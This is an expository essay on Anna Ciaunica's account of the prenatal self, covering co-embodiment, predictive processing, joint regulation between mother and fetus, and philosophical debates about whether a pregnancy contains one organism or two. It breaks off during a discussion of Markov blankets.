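# Anna Ciaunica on the prenatal self and pregnancy as shared embodiment

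## Ciaunica's approach and the idea of a minimal self

Anna Ciaunica, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Lisbon, argues that theories of the self and of consciousness should start from the fact that everyone has grown inside another person's body. Most of these theories start from an adult who perceives the world and other people from a distance. Ciaunica starts from a body that develops in constant contact with a second body, a condition she calls co-embodiment. In *Understanding the bodily roots of conscious experience*, a MIND Foundation essay for general readers, she concludes that our earliest experiences "may be fundamentally shared experiences."

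Her doctoral thesis was on the mind-body problem, particularly qualia, the felt qualities of experience. According to the Pari Center's *The Bodily Roots of Conscious Experiences in Early Life* (2024), she then studied conditions in which the sense of self, the body and social life become disconnected, including autism and depersonalisation disorder, which makes people feel detached from their own bodies and thoughts.

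### Two meanings of "minimal"

The word "self" can cover a person's name, character, memories and life story. Philosophers use the term *minimal self* for what would remain without these, the most basic sense of being a subject, before language, memory or a self-image. Someone who bites into an apple can experience its taste without thinking "I am the one tasting this." She has *pre-reflective self-consciousness*, an awareness of herself as the one who senses and acts, without any thought about herself.

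*Body ownership* is a narrower notion, the sense that this hand, and whatever one feels in it, is one's own. Psychologists study it with the rubber hand illusion, in which an experimenter hides a participant's real hand and strokes it in time with a visible rubber one, and the participant comes to feel the rubber hand as part of her body. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris (2017), in *Mentalizing homeostasis*, take such illusions as evidence that the brain treats an object as "me" when it is the most probable source of matching sights and touches. If so, body ownership rests on an estimate that the brain can learn and revise, and it matters who else was in contact with the body during that learning.

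Zahavi, the philosopher whose account Ciaunica most often argues against, uses "minimal" for a structure common to all experience, which he calls "for-me-ness". Higgins (2018) sets out the view in detail in *The 'We' in 'Me'*. Whatever I see or feel, I am aware of it directly and nobody else is. This is a fact about how I have experiences, whatever they are about. Zahavi illustrates it with physically and psychologically identical twins who stare at the same wall. An observer could find no difference between their experiences except that there are two of them. Each twin, though, could easily tell his own experience from his brother's, and his brother's would not make up for the loss of his own. On this account even depersonalised experience has for-me-ness, since a person who feels that her thoughts are not hers still has that feeling herself.

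In a 2009 paper on full-body illusions, the neuroscientist Olaf Blanke and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger looked for the simplest bodily basis of feeling like a self. Later scientific accounts describe that basis as the continuous tracking and control of the body's properties. Blanke and Metzinger draw on experiments, unlike Zahavi, but they too start from mature experience and remove everything but its simplest form.

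Ciaunica instead uses "minimal" to mean the earliest form of the self, from which the rest grows. In the MIND Foundation essay, she compares the usual approach to drawing a schematic outline of a full-grown tree, and her own minimal self to the seed. The comparison makes her question clear but fits her view imperfectly. She describes the seed as holding all the latent information about the future tree, but her larger argument is that a good part of what shapes the self comes from a second body, which implies that the soil deserves as much attention as the seed.

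### Why touch comes before vision

Ciaunica developed this idea over several papers. In "The Meeting of Bodies", an article on shared experience first published in 2017, she disputed a claim by Zahavi and the psychologist Philippe Rochat that people can share an experience only if they can already empathise, that is, grasp another person as a separate subject. She replied that the claim looks plausible because philosophers' standard example is the visual one of two people looking at the same thing. If pregnancy and the touching of infants are taken as the standard examples instead, she argued, sharing comes before empathy.

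Ciaunica and Fotopoulou (2017), in *The touched self*, extended the criticism to the minimal self. One camp held that minimal selfhood is built into experience, and the other that children acquire it through social exchange. Ciaunica and Fotopoulou thought both camps relied on a "detached" picture in which one subject faces another at a distance. They proposed instead that other bodies in physical contact with the infant's necessarily help to constitute the minimal self. A 2019 article by Ciaunica and Laura Crucianelli, "Minimal Self-Consciousness from within", continued this developmental approach. *The body comes first*, a later paper on bodily coordination between mothers and infants, draws from this article the hypothesis that mutual regulation between mother and infant might support the infant's perception of its own body.

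Ciaunica gives touch this role for several reasons. Survival depends first on what is close to the body, so a person admiring the clouds forgets them once she notices a spider beside her hand. The skin also both separates a body from its surroundings and connects it to them. Ciaunica borrows the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty's point that I can see someone who does not see me, but I cannot touch anything without being touched back. Someone holding her partner's hand learns that his skin is warm and also that hers is cold. Ciaunica also appeals to the order of development. *What is it like to be in early sensory life?* (Ciaunica, 2023) describes the womb from about 22 weeks as a place where the eyes are mostly closed, little light arrives, touch and smell are the leading senses, and another person's heartbeat is always audible.

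The argument from order is the strongest of these, since vision can hardly be the model for experience that precedes useful vision. The argument from Merleau-Ponty is weaker than it may seem. Contact always runs in both directions, even between a hand and a table, but shared experience needs a subject on each side, and whether a fetus is a subject is a separate question. The priority of touch is easier to defend after birth. *Embodied Beginnings*, an article on touch and self-awareness, points out that infants' own bodies are the object of an adult's attention and handling before the infants can look at an object together with the adult.

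### Prediction and bodily regulation

Ciaunica's other reason for looking so early comes from *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory input and correcting the errors. In *Whatever Next and Close to My Self*, Ciaunica, Roepstorff and colleagues (2021) take the theory from the philosopher Andy Clark and argue that perception helps an organism preserve itself.

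Blood glucose has to stay within certain limits. When it drops, the pancreas secretes a hormone that makes the liver release stored sugar, and the level recovers. Keeping bodily variables within survivable limits is called *homeostasis*. Most people, however, eat before their glucose has fallen far, such as at noon because a long afternoon lies ahead. Regulating the body by anticipating its needs is called *allostasis*, and it requires some way of predicting those needs.

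According to the predictive account, the brain has a model that links factors such as exertion and hours since breakfast to the state of the body. The model produces a *prior*, an expectation held, not necessarily consciously, before new sensory evidence arrives. Here the evidence comes through *interoception*, the perception of the body's own condition, which includes hunger, thirst, pain, temperature and heartbeat. If a woman's stomach feels emptier than expected, there is a prediction error, which the brain can reduce in two ways. It can revise its estimate (she is hungrier than she thought), or it can get her to eat, which brings the signals back to what it expected. The second way is *active inference*, in which organisms act to make their predictions come true.

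How far an estimate moves depends on *precision*, the confidence that the brain assigns to each source, which in mathematical terms is the inverse of its variance. In the simplest case, where both the prior and the signal follow a bell curve, the new estimate is their average weighted by precision:

new estimate = (prior precision × prior + signal precision × signal) ÷ (prior precision + signal precision)

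Suppose the brain expects a glucose level of 5.0 millimoles per litre and the signals indicate 4.2. If the prior expectation is three times as precise as the signals, the new estimate is (3 × 5.0 + 1 × 4.2) ÷ 4 = 4.8, and if the signals are three times as precise, it is 4.4. The neuroscientist Karl Friston generalised this scheme in his free energy principle. He proposed that organisms minimise a quantity called free energy, which is never smaller than the "surprise" of their sensory input, defined as −log *p*(input | model). Keeping free energy low therefore keeps an organism out of states that are improbable under its model, such as starvation.

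Each new estimate becomes the prior for the next round, so expectations build on earlier ones. Ciaunica concludes that nobody can understand adult experience in isolation from early experience, whenever consciousness begins. This updating process supports part of her conclusion, since it implies that there must have been first expectations and that, in a human being, the body formed them inside another body. It does not imply that they last. A weak prior soon disappears under new evidence, and a newborn receives a lot of it. To have effects decades later, prenatal expectations would have to be unusually precise, or would have to steer the developing brain towards some kinds of evidence and away from others. Priors also need not be conscious, so their presence before birth would not establish that a fetus experiences anything.

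### Early care, and the move to the womb

Fotopoulou and Tsakiris had already used this framework to argue that other people shape the minimal self, taking infancy as their starting point. In their view, the minimal self arises as the brain integrates sensory and motor signals into models of the body. An infant cannot feed itself, keep itself warm or move away from danger, so its caregivers do much of its homeostatic regulation through touch, by nursing, rocking, washing and holding it. During this care, signals from both bodies reach the infant's brain together. When a father giggles as he tickles his baby, for example, the baby may at first bind the sound and the sensation into one experience of its own body. Close synchrony would blur the line between self and other, while the inevitable mismatches would help the baby to tell them apart.

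They cite some experiments in support. Newborns look longer at a face that someone strokes in time with strokes on their own face than at one stroked out of time, so they can already match touch with sight. By three to five months, infants respond differently to live images of their own moving limbs than to delayed or displaced ones. In another study, infants under six months stopped crying and their heart rate fell quickly when their mothers carried them while walking, but not when their mothers held them while sitting. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris assume that a mother understands her baby equally well sitting or walking, so they attribute the difference to the movement of her body.

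These results show that infants detect synchrony and that a caregiver's body can regulate an infant's, but not that either process forms the sense of being a subject. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris themselves call the research on touch in human infants sparse and mostly correlational. They also claim only that care determines the particular quality of the infant's experience. They say evolution provides the capacity for a minimal self, and that an infant without care would die but would not be an unconscious "zombie".

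Moving the starting point to the womb changes this argument in two respects. First, contact in the womb is continuous and no stage of development precedes it, whereas after birth contact comes and goes, caregivers differ, and one can at least imagine an infant that has a bodily self of its own before it encounters other people. Second, the move removes the caregiver's mind from the explanation. Skeptics could attribute the effects of touch after birth to the parental sensitivity it conveys, but a pregnant woman's body can sustain the fetus without her knowing that she is pregnant. However, researchers have far less evidence to draw on with a fetus than with a newborn, whose gaze they can watch.

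### Zahavi's reply and Higgins's middle position

Zahavi answered Ciaunica and Fotopoulou in the volume that contained their chapter. In their *Introduction* to the book, Tewes, Durt and Fuchs present it as an open question whether relations with others are the basis of selfhood at every level or whether there is a "thinner" self beneath them. According to Higgins, Zahavi replied that his critics had described what infants experience and how other people influence it, but had left out the crucial element. An influence on experience presupposes someone who has the experience, and by the minimal self he means only this bare having of experience.

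Zahavi could also reply to the argument from pregnancy that explaining how selfhood arises does not explain what selfhood is. Someone's hand drew every triangle on every blackboard, but the hand is not part of what a triangle is. He could accept every fact about the womb and keep his definition. The concession by Fotopoulou and Tsakiris makes this easier for him, because a claim about the quality of experience does not affect its for-me-ness. To contradict him, Ciaunica has to defend the stronger thesis of "The Touched Self", that other bodies are part of what the minimal self consists in as well as causes of it. Facts about development directly support the causal thesis, but the thesis that other bodies partly constitute the self needs a further argument. The universality of gestation does not provide one, because a cause can be universal too.

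Other critics have found weaknesses in Zahavi's position too. Bower, in *Sociality and the minimal self*, objects that an asocial minimal self makes the unity of the whole self hard to understand, and that Zahavi arrives at it partly by interpreting "social" too narrowly. Higgins objects that for-me-ness alone is so thin that it is little more than a logical precondition for any consciousness, whether a bat's or a baby's. Actual human experience always belongs to a living body, and other people affect that body from the start.

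Higgins therefore proposes that the individual and shared sides of selfhood arise together. He calls them "equiprimordial", meaning that neither develops before the other or derives from it. He accepts for-me-ness and denies only that it comes first. His main evidence is from newborns, who have little control over their own attention. During breastfeeding, for example, a mother jiggles the baby to prompt it to resume, and so steers its attention. He then extends the argument to the fetus. If bodily self-awareness first appears before birth, as some philosophers think, it appears inside another person's uterus, through which all the fetus's stimulation passes. If consciousness instead requires connections between the thalamus and cortex, which he says begin to develop at 24 to 28 weeks, the social shaping of the fetus is already under way before it becomes conscious.

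Higgins's position is easier to defend than the two closest to it, partly because it claims less. He allows that for-me-ness could in theory exist without any relation to others, and imagines a child brought to term in an artificial womb who might have it. His claim about human beings concerns the normal course of development, and Zahavi could accept most of it. The argument is weakest where it moves from "another person provides this environment" to "this environment is social". A fetus also depends on oxygen, but that doesn't make oxygen a social partner. The mother's body counts as more than surroundings only if it responds to the fetus as well as sustaining it, which is a question for physiology.

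## How mother and fetus regulate their bodies together

In *The first prior* (2021), Ciaunica, Constant, Preissl and Fotopoulou argue that a pregnant woman's body and the fetus's regulate each other, and that the brain forms its first expectations under these conditions. They think that work on predictive processing has overlooked this starting point. Their argument has four steps:

1. What people perceive depends partly on expectations they formed earlier.
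2. The earliest of these expectations form in the womb.
3. The womb is part of another person's body, which regulates itself.
4. The first expectations therefore concern a body that two organisms regulate together.

The first premise is the standard predictive account, and the third is plain biology. The second depends on when the fetal nervous system can first learn from the signals it receives, which has to be settled by experiment. The conclusion can be read in two ways. The premises support the weaker reading, that the first expectations are adjusted to a jointly regulated body, but they do not show that the fetus has any sense of sharing one. A fetal brain could form expectations about glucose or warmth without representing the fact that a second body helps to control them, just as a thermometer in a shared flat measures a temperature that both tenants affect without its reading containing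 any information about the tenants.

Allen and Tsakiris had earlier used almost the same title for a different idea. According to *The body as first prior*, an organism's main imperative is to maintain homeostasis, so the brain gives expectations about the body's internal condition a privileged place in its hierarchy. These expectations also help to keep a person's sense of self stable. "First" here means first in rank, so an adult whose brain firmly expects a body temperature of about 37°C has such a prior, however she acquired it. Ciaunica and her coauthors use "first" to mean first in time, and ask how people acquire these expectations.

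Veissière and colleagues argued that social and cultural interaction is one important source of priors. In *Thinking through prior bodies*, Allen, Legrand and colleagues (2020) add a bodily source, in which the brain uses its own internal state to estimate how much uncertainty to expect, in itself and in other people. These two sources would be hard to separate before birth, since the internal state of the fetus depends on another person's body.

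### Co-embodiment and the mother's stress response

Two organisms are *co-embodied* when neither can regulate its bodily states independently of the other. Ciaunica and her coauthors illustrate this by comparing pregnancy with two people sharing a pair of trousers. The two people have to coordinate their steps, and if one trips, the other probably will too. But each still has her own blood and body temperature, and they can take the trousers off. When a pregnant woman falls, the fetus falls with her and is also exposed to the changes in her body afterwards. Within seconds she releases adrenaline and her heart speeds up, and over the following minutes the stress hormone cortisol rises in her blood. Ciaunica and her coauthors say the fetus cannot escape this response.

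That claim is true of the fall but too strong for the hormones. An enzyme in the placenta, 11β-HSD2, converts an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the mother's cortisol into inactive cortisone as it crosses. Because of this barrier, doctors give the synthetic steroid betamethasone to women who are likely to deliver early. The enzyme inactivates little of it, so enough reaches the fetus to help its lungs mature faster.

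Some 10 or 20 percent of the mother's cortisol still gets through the placental barrier. Her blood contains roughly ten times as much cortisol as the blood of the fetus, so this fraction can make up a good part of the fetal level. Her stress can also affect the fetus without any hormone crossing, because adrenaline narrows the arteries that supply the uterus and less blood reaches the placenta.

Heart rates provide evidence of a faster connection. *Therapeutic Alliance as Active Inference*, which reviews earlier findings, reports that when a mother's heart rate rises under stress, the fetal rate rises within a second, and that both rates fall at night. Cortisol cannot act within a second, so if the reported timing is correct, the fetus must be responding to something else, perhaps sound or movement. The review calls this synchrony "bilateral", but the two rates could rise and fall together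 even if only the mother influenced the fetus.

How far co-embodiment goes therefore depends on the bodily variable. Temperature comes close to fitting the definition. The fetus is about half a degree warmer than its mother and loses most of its heat through her blood, so if she has a fever, it warms up too. But the placenta largely shields the fetus from her cortisol, and the fetal heart has its own pacemaker and beats nearly twice as fast as hers. A definition that treats independence as all or nothing leaves out these differences, which matter for working out what a fetal brain could learn from the mother's body.

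### Regulation in both directions

Ciaunica and her coauthors use the term *co-homeostasis* for two-way regulation between two co-embodied organisms. This requires that changes in the fetus also alter the mother's body in ways that help keep one or both of them within survivable limits.

Mother and embryo begin to influence each other at implantation, about a week after fertilisation, when the embryo is a hollow ball of cells called a blastocyst. *Pregnant Agencies* (Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher, 2020) describes how the blastocyst secretes the hormone hCG, which removes substances that would stop it from sticking to the lining of the uterus. The blastocyst then rolls along the lining, helped by a receptor called L-selectin, until it reaches a receptive place. This attachment is too weak to hold it, so some of the mother's cells must also change into specialised types that support implantation.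 The blastocyst and the mother's cells have to do this within a short period called the implantation window. According to clinical studies cited in the paper, about 75 percent of pregnancy losses happen at this stage, and the cause can be in the embryo or the lining.

hCG, the hormone that pregnancy tests detect, also acts on the mother's ovary. It prompts the ovary to go on producing progesterone, without which she would menstruate and lose the embryo. A cluster of cells too small for her to notice thus alters her hormonal cycle, and its survival depends on the result.

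The placenta then takes over. According to Oxford University Press's *The Placenta and the Integration of Mother and Fetus*, it consists of tissue from both the embryo and the uterus. Maternal blood flows around tiny branching structures that contain fetal blood vessels. The two bloodstreams do not normally mix, but oxygen and nutrients pass to the fetus, and carbon dioxide and other waste pass to the mother. The mother also supplies antibodies, mostly in the last months of pregnancy.

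The removal of carbon dioxide from the fetus is a good example of co-homeostasis. The gas moves from fetus to mother only because her blood contains less of it. After the first two months or so, the placenta, which is partly a fetal organ, produces most of the progesterone in the mother's body, and progesterone makes her breathe more deeply. This lowers the pressure of carbon dioxide in her arteries from about 40 millimetres of mercury to about 30, which makes it easier for the fetus to get rid of its own and helps to keep fetal blood within its limits.

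Kicks are a more familiar example of two-way influence. A woman who feels a kick may rub her belly or change position, which alters the pressure on the fetus and may set off further movement. She also responds involuntarily. The developmental psychologist Janet DiPietro and her colleagues found that pregnant women's skin conductance, a sign of arousal, tends to rise within seconds of a fetal movement, even when they do not notice the movement. This interaction counts as homeostasis only if it helps to keep some variable within limits, and it is not obvious which variable that would be. Posture is a clearer case. Late in pregnancy, a woman who lies on her back may feel faint because the uterus presses on the large vein that returns blood to her heart. Turning onto her side restores blood flow to her own organs and to the placenta.

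### Glucose in two bodies

Transporter proteins carry glucose across the placenta from the side with the higher concentration to the side with the lower. The mother's insulin hardly crosses, so her pancreas and liver control the supply of glucose, while the fetus's own insulin affects how fast its tissues use it.

A simplified calculation shows how the two levels are connected. When fetal glucose is steady, the amount that crosses equals the amount the fetus uses. If the amount that crosses is also proportional to the difference between the two levels, then

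fetal glucose = maternal glucose − (fetal use ÷ ease of transfer)

Suppose that a difference of 1.0 millimoles per litre is just enough to supply what the fetus normally uses. If the mother's level is 5.0, the fetal level is 4.0, which is realistic for a healthy pregnancy. When hers rises to 6.5 after a meal, the fetal level settles at 5.5, and if she goes without food and hers drops to 4.2, it settles at 3.2. The fetus has little control over these swings. It stays within its limits mainly because the mother stays within hers. (The calculation leaves out the glucose that the placenta itself consumes, which is a considerable amount.)

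If the mother has poorly controlled diabetes and her level is 9.0, the fetal level would be 8.0 with normal use. But high glucose makes the fetal pancreas release more insulin, which makes fetal tissues take up more glucose. If their use doubles, the fetal level falls to 7.0 and twice as much glucose crosses the placenta. The fetus stores much of the excess as fat, which is why babies of diabetic mothers are often large. The Danish physician Jørgen Pedersen proposed this explanation in the 1950s. At birth the mother's supply stops but the extra insulin remains, so the newborn's glucose can fall dangerously low within hours.

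The fetus regulates its glucose, and in doing so it changes how much leaves the mother's blood. The mother has much more influence, however. In a healthy pregnancy, her liver can easily replace the glucose the fetus takes, whereas the fetus has no good substitute for her supply. Joint regulation can also do harm, as in the diabetic case, where the insulin that lowers fetal glucose also causes the overgrowth.

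In the second half of pregnancy, hormones from the placenta make the mother's tissues less responsive to insulin, which leaves more glucose in her blood for the fetus. Her pancreas normally compensates by producing more insulin. If it cannot produce enough, she develops gestational diabetes.

### Who anticipates the fetus's needs?

*The first prior* also proposes a division of labour until about week 20 of pregnancy. The fetus is "homeostatic", meaning that it corrects disturbances as they occur. The mother's regulation is allostatic, meaning that it prepares for the future needs of both. In early pregnancy, for example, women build up fat that they will draw on months later, when the fetus is growing fastest. This happens even if they do not know they are pregnant.

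Research on early fetal behaviour fits the first half of the proposal. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher report that between weeks 7 and 13 most movements originate in the spinal cord, since the motor cortex has not yet developed. They also describe a simple corrective cycle. The fetus swallows and digests amniotic fluid, then releases urine, which changes the fluid it will swallow next. In this way it comes to regulate the fluid's amount and composition. But "homeostatic" overstates what the fetus can do for itself at this age. Its pancreas starts to make insulin around the end of the third month and responds only weakly to glucose for some time afterwards. The mother does much of the correction, as well as the anticipation.

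The other half of the proposal, that the mother's regulation is allostatic, needs a larger qualification. *Giving a good start to a new life* (2019), a review of how the maternal brain adapts to pregnancy, also describes her adjustments as allostatic. It attributes them partly to her ovaries and pituitary gland and partly to hormones from the placenta and fetus, which act on her brain. The anticipation happens in the mother's body, but tissue that grew from the embryo helps cause it, which supports co-homeostasis better than a neat division between two regulators. The review adds that allostasis strains the body, an effect called allostatic load, and that many women are already under this strain when they become pregnant, for instance because of poverty or poor mental health. So if early expectations adapt to the mother's regulation, they also adapt to the conditions she lives in.

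The week-20 proposal leaves open when the fetus starts to anticipate its own needs, and how anyone could tell. Fetal breathing shows why this is hard to tell. From about week 10, the fetus makes breathing movements, although its lungs are full of fluid and its oxygen comes through the placenta. This looks like practice for birth, and newborns who have not made these movements are at risk of collapsed lungs. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher reject this interpretation because only an outside observer knows that birth is coming. In their view, the movements serve a present function by regulating fluid and pressure in the lungs. If they are right, behaviour that is useful later is no evidence that the fetus predicts anything. *The fetus/infant*, another active-inference account, treats mother and fetus as two agents with coupled generative models, which each uses to predict its own sensations.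 Here too, researchers would need a way to distinguish a fetus that predicts from one that only reacts.

### Mother and fetus as participants

Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher reach a similar picture of pregnancy without relying on prediction. They work in the *enactive* tradition, which holds that mind is continuous with life and begins in the ways that organisms keep themselves going. Every organism, they say, must take in matter and energy to go on producing itself, but would dissolve into its surroundings if it were open to everything. It becomes an individual by managing this tension, a process that never ends.

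On this view, an organism is an *agent* if it is in the process of distinguishing itself from its surroundings, it regulates some of its exchanges with them, and the norms by which things go well or badly for it come from its own organisation, at a minimum from its need to stay alive. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher argue that the embryo meets all three conditions at implantation. It has produced its own outer layer, it responds to signals from the uterus, and it acts according to its own metabolism. They reject the common picture of an invading embryo and a passive or hostile host, citing evolutionary work according to which mother and embryo adapted to each other over the history of placental mammals.

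Ciaunica and her co-authors conclude that pregnancy consists of two developing organisms and a relation between them, which is itself an organised process. Both organisms depend on this relation while it lasts, but it does not fully determine either of them. They borrow the phrase "not one, not two" to describe this arrangement.

Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher's account gives Ciaunica a reason she needs for treating the fetus as an active party long before it has a working brain. But bacteria that swim towards food also meet their three conditions for agency, so an agent in this sense is far from being a subject of experience. The order of development is also a problem for the idea that the shared body comes first. The embryo forms its outer layer before it attaches to the uterus, and in fertility clinics it does this in a dish. By their criteria, then, some self-production and self-distinction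 come before any joint regulation with the mother's body. The argument about first expectations still holds, because an embryo at this stage has no nervous system to form them, but "first" has to refer to those expectations and not to the start of the organism.

### How much work does the body do?

*Body as First Teacher* (2023) argues more generally that most active-inference accounts are "embodied" only in a weak and possibly trivial sense. In a theory where the brain predicts signals from the heart and stomach, the body only supplies data, and a machine that sent the same signals would do just as well. Some accounts make stronger claims, but according to the article these do not follow from the active-inference framework.

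The first part of this objection has limited force against *The first prior*. In co-homeostasis, the mother's body not only sends signals but also supplies the glucose and oxygen the fetal brain needs, and hormones from the placenta change how her own body works. The second part is harder to answer, because the evidence for all of this comes from physiology, and a physiologist could accept it without ever having heard of free energy. Active inference adds the hypothesis that the fetal brain then turns these conditions into expectations, and this step has the least direct evidence.

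*Body as First Teacher* proposes that rhythmic signals from the internal organs shape the developing brain before birth, a hypothesis it calls *visceral afferent training*. It focuses on signals from the heart and blood vessels, and suggests three ways they could have this effect. The signals could stimulate neurons to develop, since many neurons need activity to mature. Their regular beat could give the brain an easy first pattern to model. The rhythm could also help different brain networks coordinate their oscillations.

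This hypothesis is more specific than the claim that early conditions create lasting expectations, so it is easier to test. The rhythms that do the training come primarily from the fetus's own body, whose heart begins to beat about six weeks into the pregnancy. The mother's slower heartbeat could also contribute, but the hypothesis doesn't require it. To support Ciaunica's version, researchers would have to find effects that depend specifically on the mother's rhythms. They could study babies born very early, who lose her heartbeat and the regulation that the placenta provides while their own hearts keep beating. However, illness and intensive care also affect these babies' development, and it would be difficult to separate those effects from the effects of losing the mother's body.

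## The boundary between mother and fetus

Ciaunica defines co-embodiment as a relation between two organisms, but philosophers disagree about whether a pregnancy contains two.

### One organism or two?

On the *container view*, the fetus is inside the pregnant woman but is not part of her. The philosophers Barry Smith and Berit Brogaard compare the fetus to a tub of yogurt in a refrigerator, and birth to an astronaut leaving her spaceship. They hold that a new human being begins sixteen days after conception, at gastrulation, when the embryo's cells rearrange into layers.

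In *Were You a Part of Your Mother?* (2019), Elselijn Kingma objects that philosophers have mostly assumed this view without arguing for it. She applies four criteria that biologists and philosophers use to decide what belongs to an organism. The fetus lies within the internal environment that the mother's body keeps stable. Her body also adjusts to the fetus, for instance by pumping more blood. The placenta and umbilical cord connect the two physically, with no membrane between them. The mother's immune system normally tolerates the fetus. Kingma tentatively concludes that the fetus is part of the mother, much as a kidney is.

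Kingma argues that the fetus can regulate some of its own states, such as its glucose, and still be part of the mother, because parts of organisms often do this. Every cell maintains its own interior, and the testes stay cooler than the rest of the body. Competition for nutrients does not show that the fetus is separate either, since muscles and gut compete for oxygen. Her claim is only about organisms. It does not rule out that the fetus is also an organism or a person, and no moral conclusion follows from it.

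Smith and Brogaard also hold that no human being can be part of another. Kingma (2020), in *Nine months*, points out that if they are right about this and the fetus is part of its mother, human organisms begin at birth. This is hard to accept, because a new mother seems to be holding the very thing she was pregnant with. Finn (2023), in *The Mereotopology of Pregnancy*, shows that the conflict comes from combining three claims:

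1. The fetus is a human organism.
2. The fetus is part of the mother.
3. No human organism can be part of another.

These three claims cannot all be true, but any two of them are consistent. Someone who accepts Kingma's argument for the second can therefore still count two organisms by rejecting the third.

Meincke (2021), in *One or two?*, blames the difficulty on the assumption that organisms are things with sharp boundaries. She regards them as processes, which exist only by changing, as a river exists only by flowing. Just before a river forks, its currents have already begun to separate although the water is still continuous. Meincke says that there is then neither one river nor two, and that a pregnancy is likewise between one organism and two. The division is unequal, because a fetus cannot exist without an organism that gestates it, while that organism can exist without a fetus. The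 division also continues after birth, since breastfeeding still connects the two bodies, and Meincke speaks of "postnatal pregnancy".

This *process view* describes the gradual separation well, but the number of organisms can be indeterminate even if organisms are not processes. Similarly, it can be unclear whether a hill with two summits is one hill or two. Extending the view to breastfeeding also oddly implies that a formula-fed newborn is closer to being a complete individual than its breastfed twin.

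Co-embodiment is consistent with the container view, since a thing can depend on what contains it, but comparing the mother to a refrigerator is misleading because mother and fetus regulate each other. If the fetus is part of the mother, co-embodiment requires that it also already be an organism. If human organisms begin at birth, the mother has no second organism to be co-embodied with during pregnancy. To adopt the process view, Ciaunica would have to speak of one organism and another still forming.

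Her definition fits best with the possibility that mother and fetus could overlap, sharing some parts although neither is part of the other, like two houses with a common wall. According to Geddes (2022), in *Pregnancy, Parthood and Proper Overlap*, Kingma does not consider this possibility. The placenta is the obvious candidate for a shared part. *Is the fetus a resident or a body part?*, a short statement of Kingma's case published by Oxford University Press, describes it as a mixture of fetal and maternal cells with no clear boundary between them. Overlap allows for two organisms without making one human being part of another, and it gives them an organ through which each affects the other.

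### How many individuals form in an embryo

In *Nested selves*, Ciaunica, Levin and colleagues (2023) connect pregnancy with an earlier stage of development, when interactions between cells determine how many individuals there will be. This happens in the blastoderm, the sheet of cells from which an embryo forms. In *Disgust as a primary emotional system and its clinical relevance*, Tolchinsky, Ellis and colleagues (2024) write that when an experimenter makes temporary scratches in the blastoderm, the cells on each side of a scratch organise themselves into separate embryos. If the pieces heal together, the result is conjoined twins.

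The scratches do not alter any genes, so genes alone cannot determine the number of individuals. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) puts the possible number at zero to about half a dozen. Each cell in the sheet is surrounded by other cells, so the cells have to use signals to establish which neighbours belong to the same body. A human embryo can also divide into identical twins until about two weeks after fertilisation.

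The scratched blastoderm is good evidence that organisms make their own boundaries as they develop, but weaker evidence that the fetus makes its boundary together with its mother. The relevant interactions take place among the embryo's own cells, and the classic experiments used bird eggs, which develop outside the mother's body. Levin and his coauthors call each resulting individual a "self", but at this stage, before any of them has a nervous system, that can only mean a group of cells that builds one body.

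### Two immune systems

Theories of selfhood usually concentrate on the brain. Ciaunica and colleagues add the immune system, because it also helps organise and maintain the body as a distinct system. It must respond differently to the body's own cells and to bacteria, and does so without thought or awareness. In pregnancy, two immune systems must coordinate an exchange of resources and information that keeps both organisms alive. *The fetus/infant* adopts their paper's idea that immune and neural organisation together support a distinction between self and non-self that comes before cognition.

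The fetus is a puzzle for immunology. Almost all human cells carry surface molecules, called MHC or HLA markers, that vary from person to person. A transplanted kidney with foreign markers provokes rejection unless doctors suppress the recipient's immune system. The fetus inherits half of its markers from its father, so it is also partly foreign to the mother's immune system.

Tolchinsky and colleagues give a common explanation that the mother's immune response is partly turned down during pregnancy. Devanesan (2024), in *Pregnancy, a test case for immunology*, shows that this leaves out much of what happens. About 70 percent of the immune cells in the lining of the pregnant uterus are natural killer cells. These respond to the fetal markers, but they help the placenta grow into the lining and attract new blood vessels instead of destroying the fetal cells. Doctors based immune therapies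 for repeated miscarriage on the older idea of rejection, and almost all of these therapies have failed.

The mother's response also changes over time. Implantation involves strong inflammation, which breaks down and rebuilds part of the uterine lining. A long anti-inflammatory phase follows while the fetus grows, and inflammation returns to start labour. Some studies suggest that greater difference between the parents' markers helps pregnancy succeed. In a pooled analysis, couples who shared certain markers had modestly higher odds of repeated pregnancy loss (1.44 times the odds for one group of markers and 1.33 times for another), although the individual studies disagree.

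The fetus contributes to this accommodation. Researchers once thought it reacted weakly to maternal cells because its immune system was immature. Meincke cites newer work in which fetal immune cells actively suppress such reactions during the first two trimesters. Towards the end of pregnancy, the fetal immune system is more likely to react to foreign material.

Devanesan uses these findings to separate two meanings of "self" in immunology. The first is the set of cells that descend from the same fertilised egg and carry the same markers, and the second is whatever the immune system tolerates. The fetus is foreign to the mother in the first sense but self in the second. This seems paradoxical only if the immune system tolerates nothing but the body's own cells, an assumption Devanesan rejects because healthy people also tolerate gut bacteria.

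The philosopher Thomas Pradeu proposes abandoning the distinction between self and nonself. He argues that immune systems react to sudden, strong changes in the molecules they encounter, wherever these come from, and that they tolerate the fetus because its molecules appear gradually. Devanesan replies that the fetus does set off an immune response, and that gradual exposure cannot explain why this response helps the placenta grow. The immune cells of the uterus are also specialised before they encounter a fetus. He thinks they evolved receptors that recognise fetal markers and trigger this response.

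If Devanesan is right, the mother's immune system recognises the fetus as different and supports it anyway. Tolerance would then be poor evidence that something is part of an organism, which would weaken one of Kingma's four criteria. Devanesan's view would support the claim in *Nested selves* that two systems negotiate, but it gives no reason to think that they merge into one self. An immunological self also doesn't have to match a subject of experience. Identical twins carry the same markers and can usually accept each other's kidneys, but the twins facing a wall in Zahavi's example are two subjects.

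### Placenta and Markov blanket

*Nested selves* describes the relation between mother and fetus with a concept from statistics. A *Markov blanket* is a set of states that, once known, makes what lies inside a system statistically independent of what lies outside. If I stands for the internal states, E for the external states and B for the blanket, then

p(I, E | B) = p(I | B) × p(E | B)

Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. According to *Sentient Self-Organization* (2017), the blanket around a set of variables in a network of causes consists of their direct causes, their direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The other causes belong in it because, once an effect is known, learning about one of its causes can tell you about the others. For example, if the grass is wet and the sprinkler was off, it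 has probably rained.

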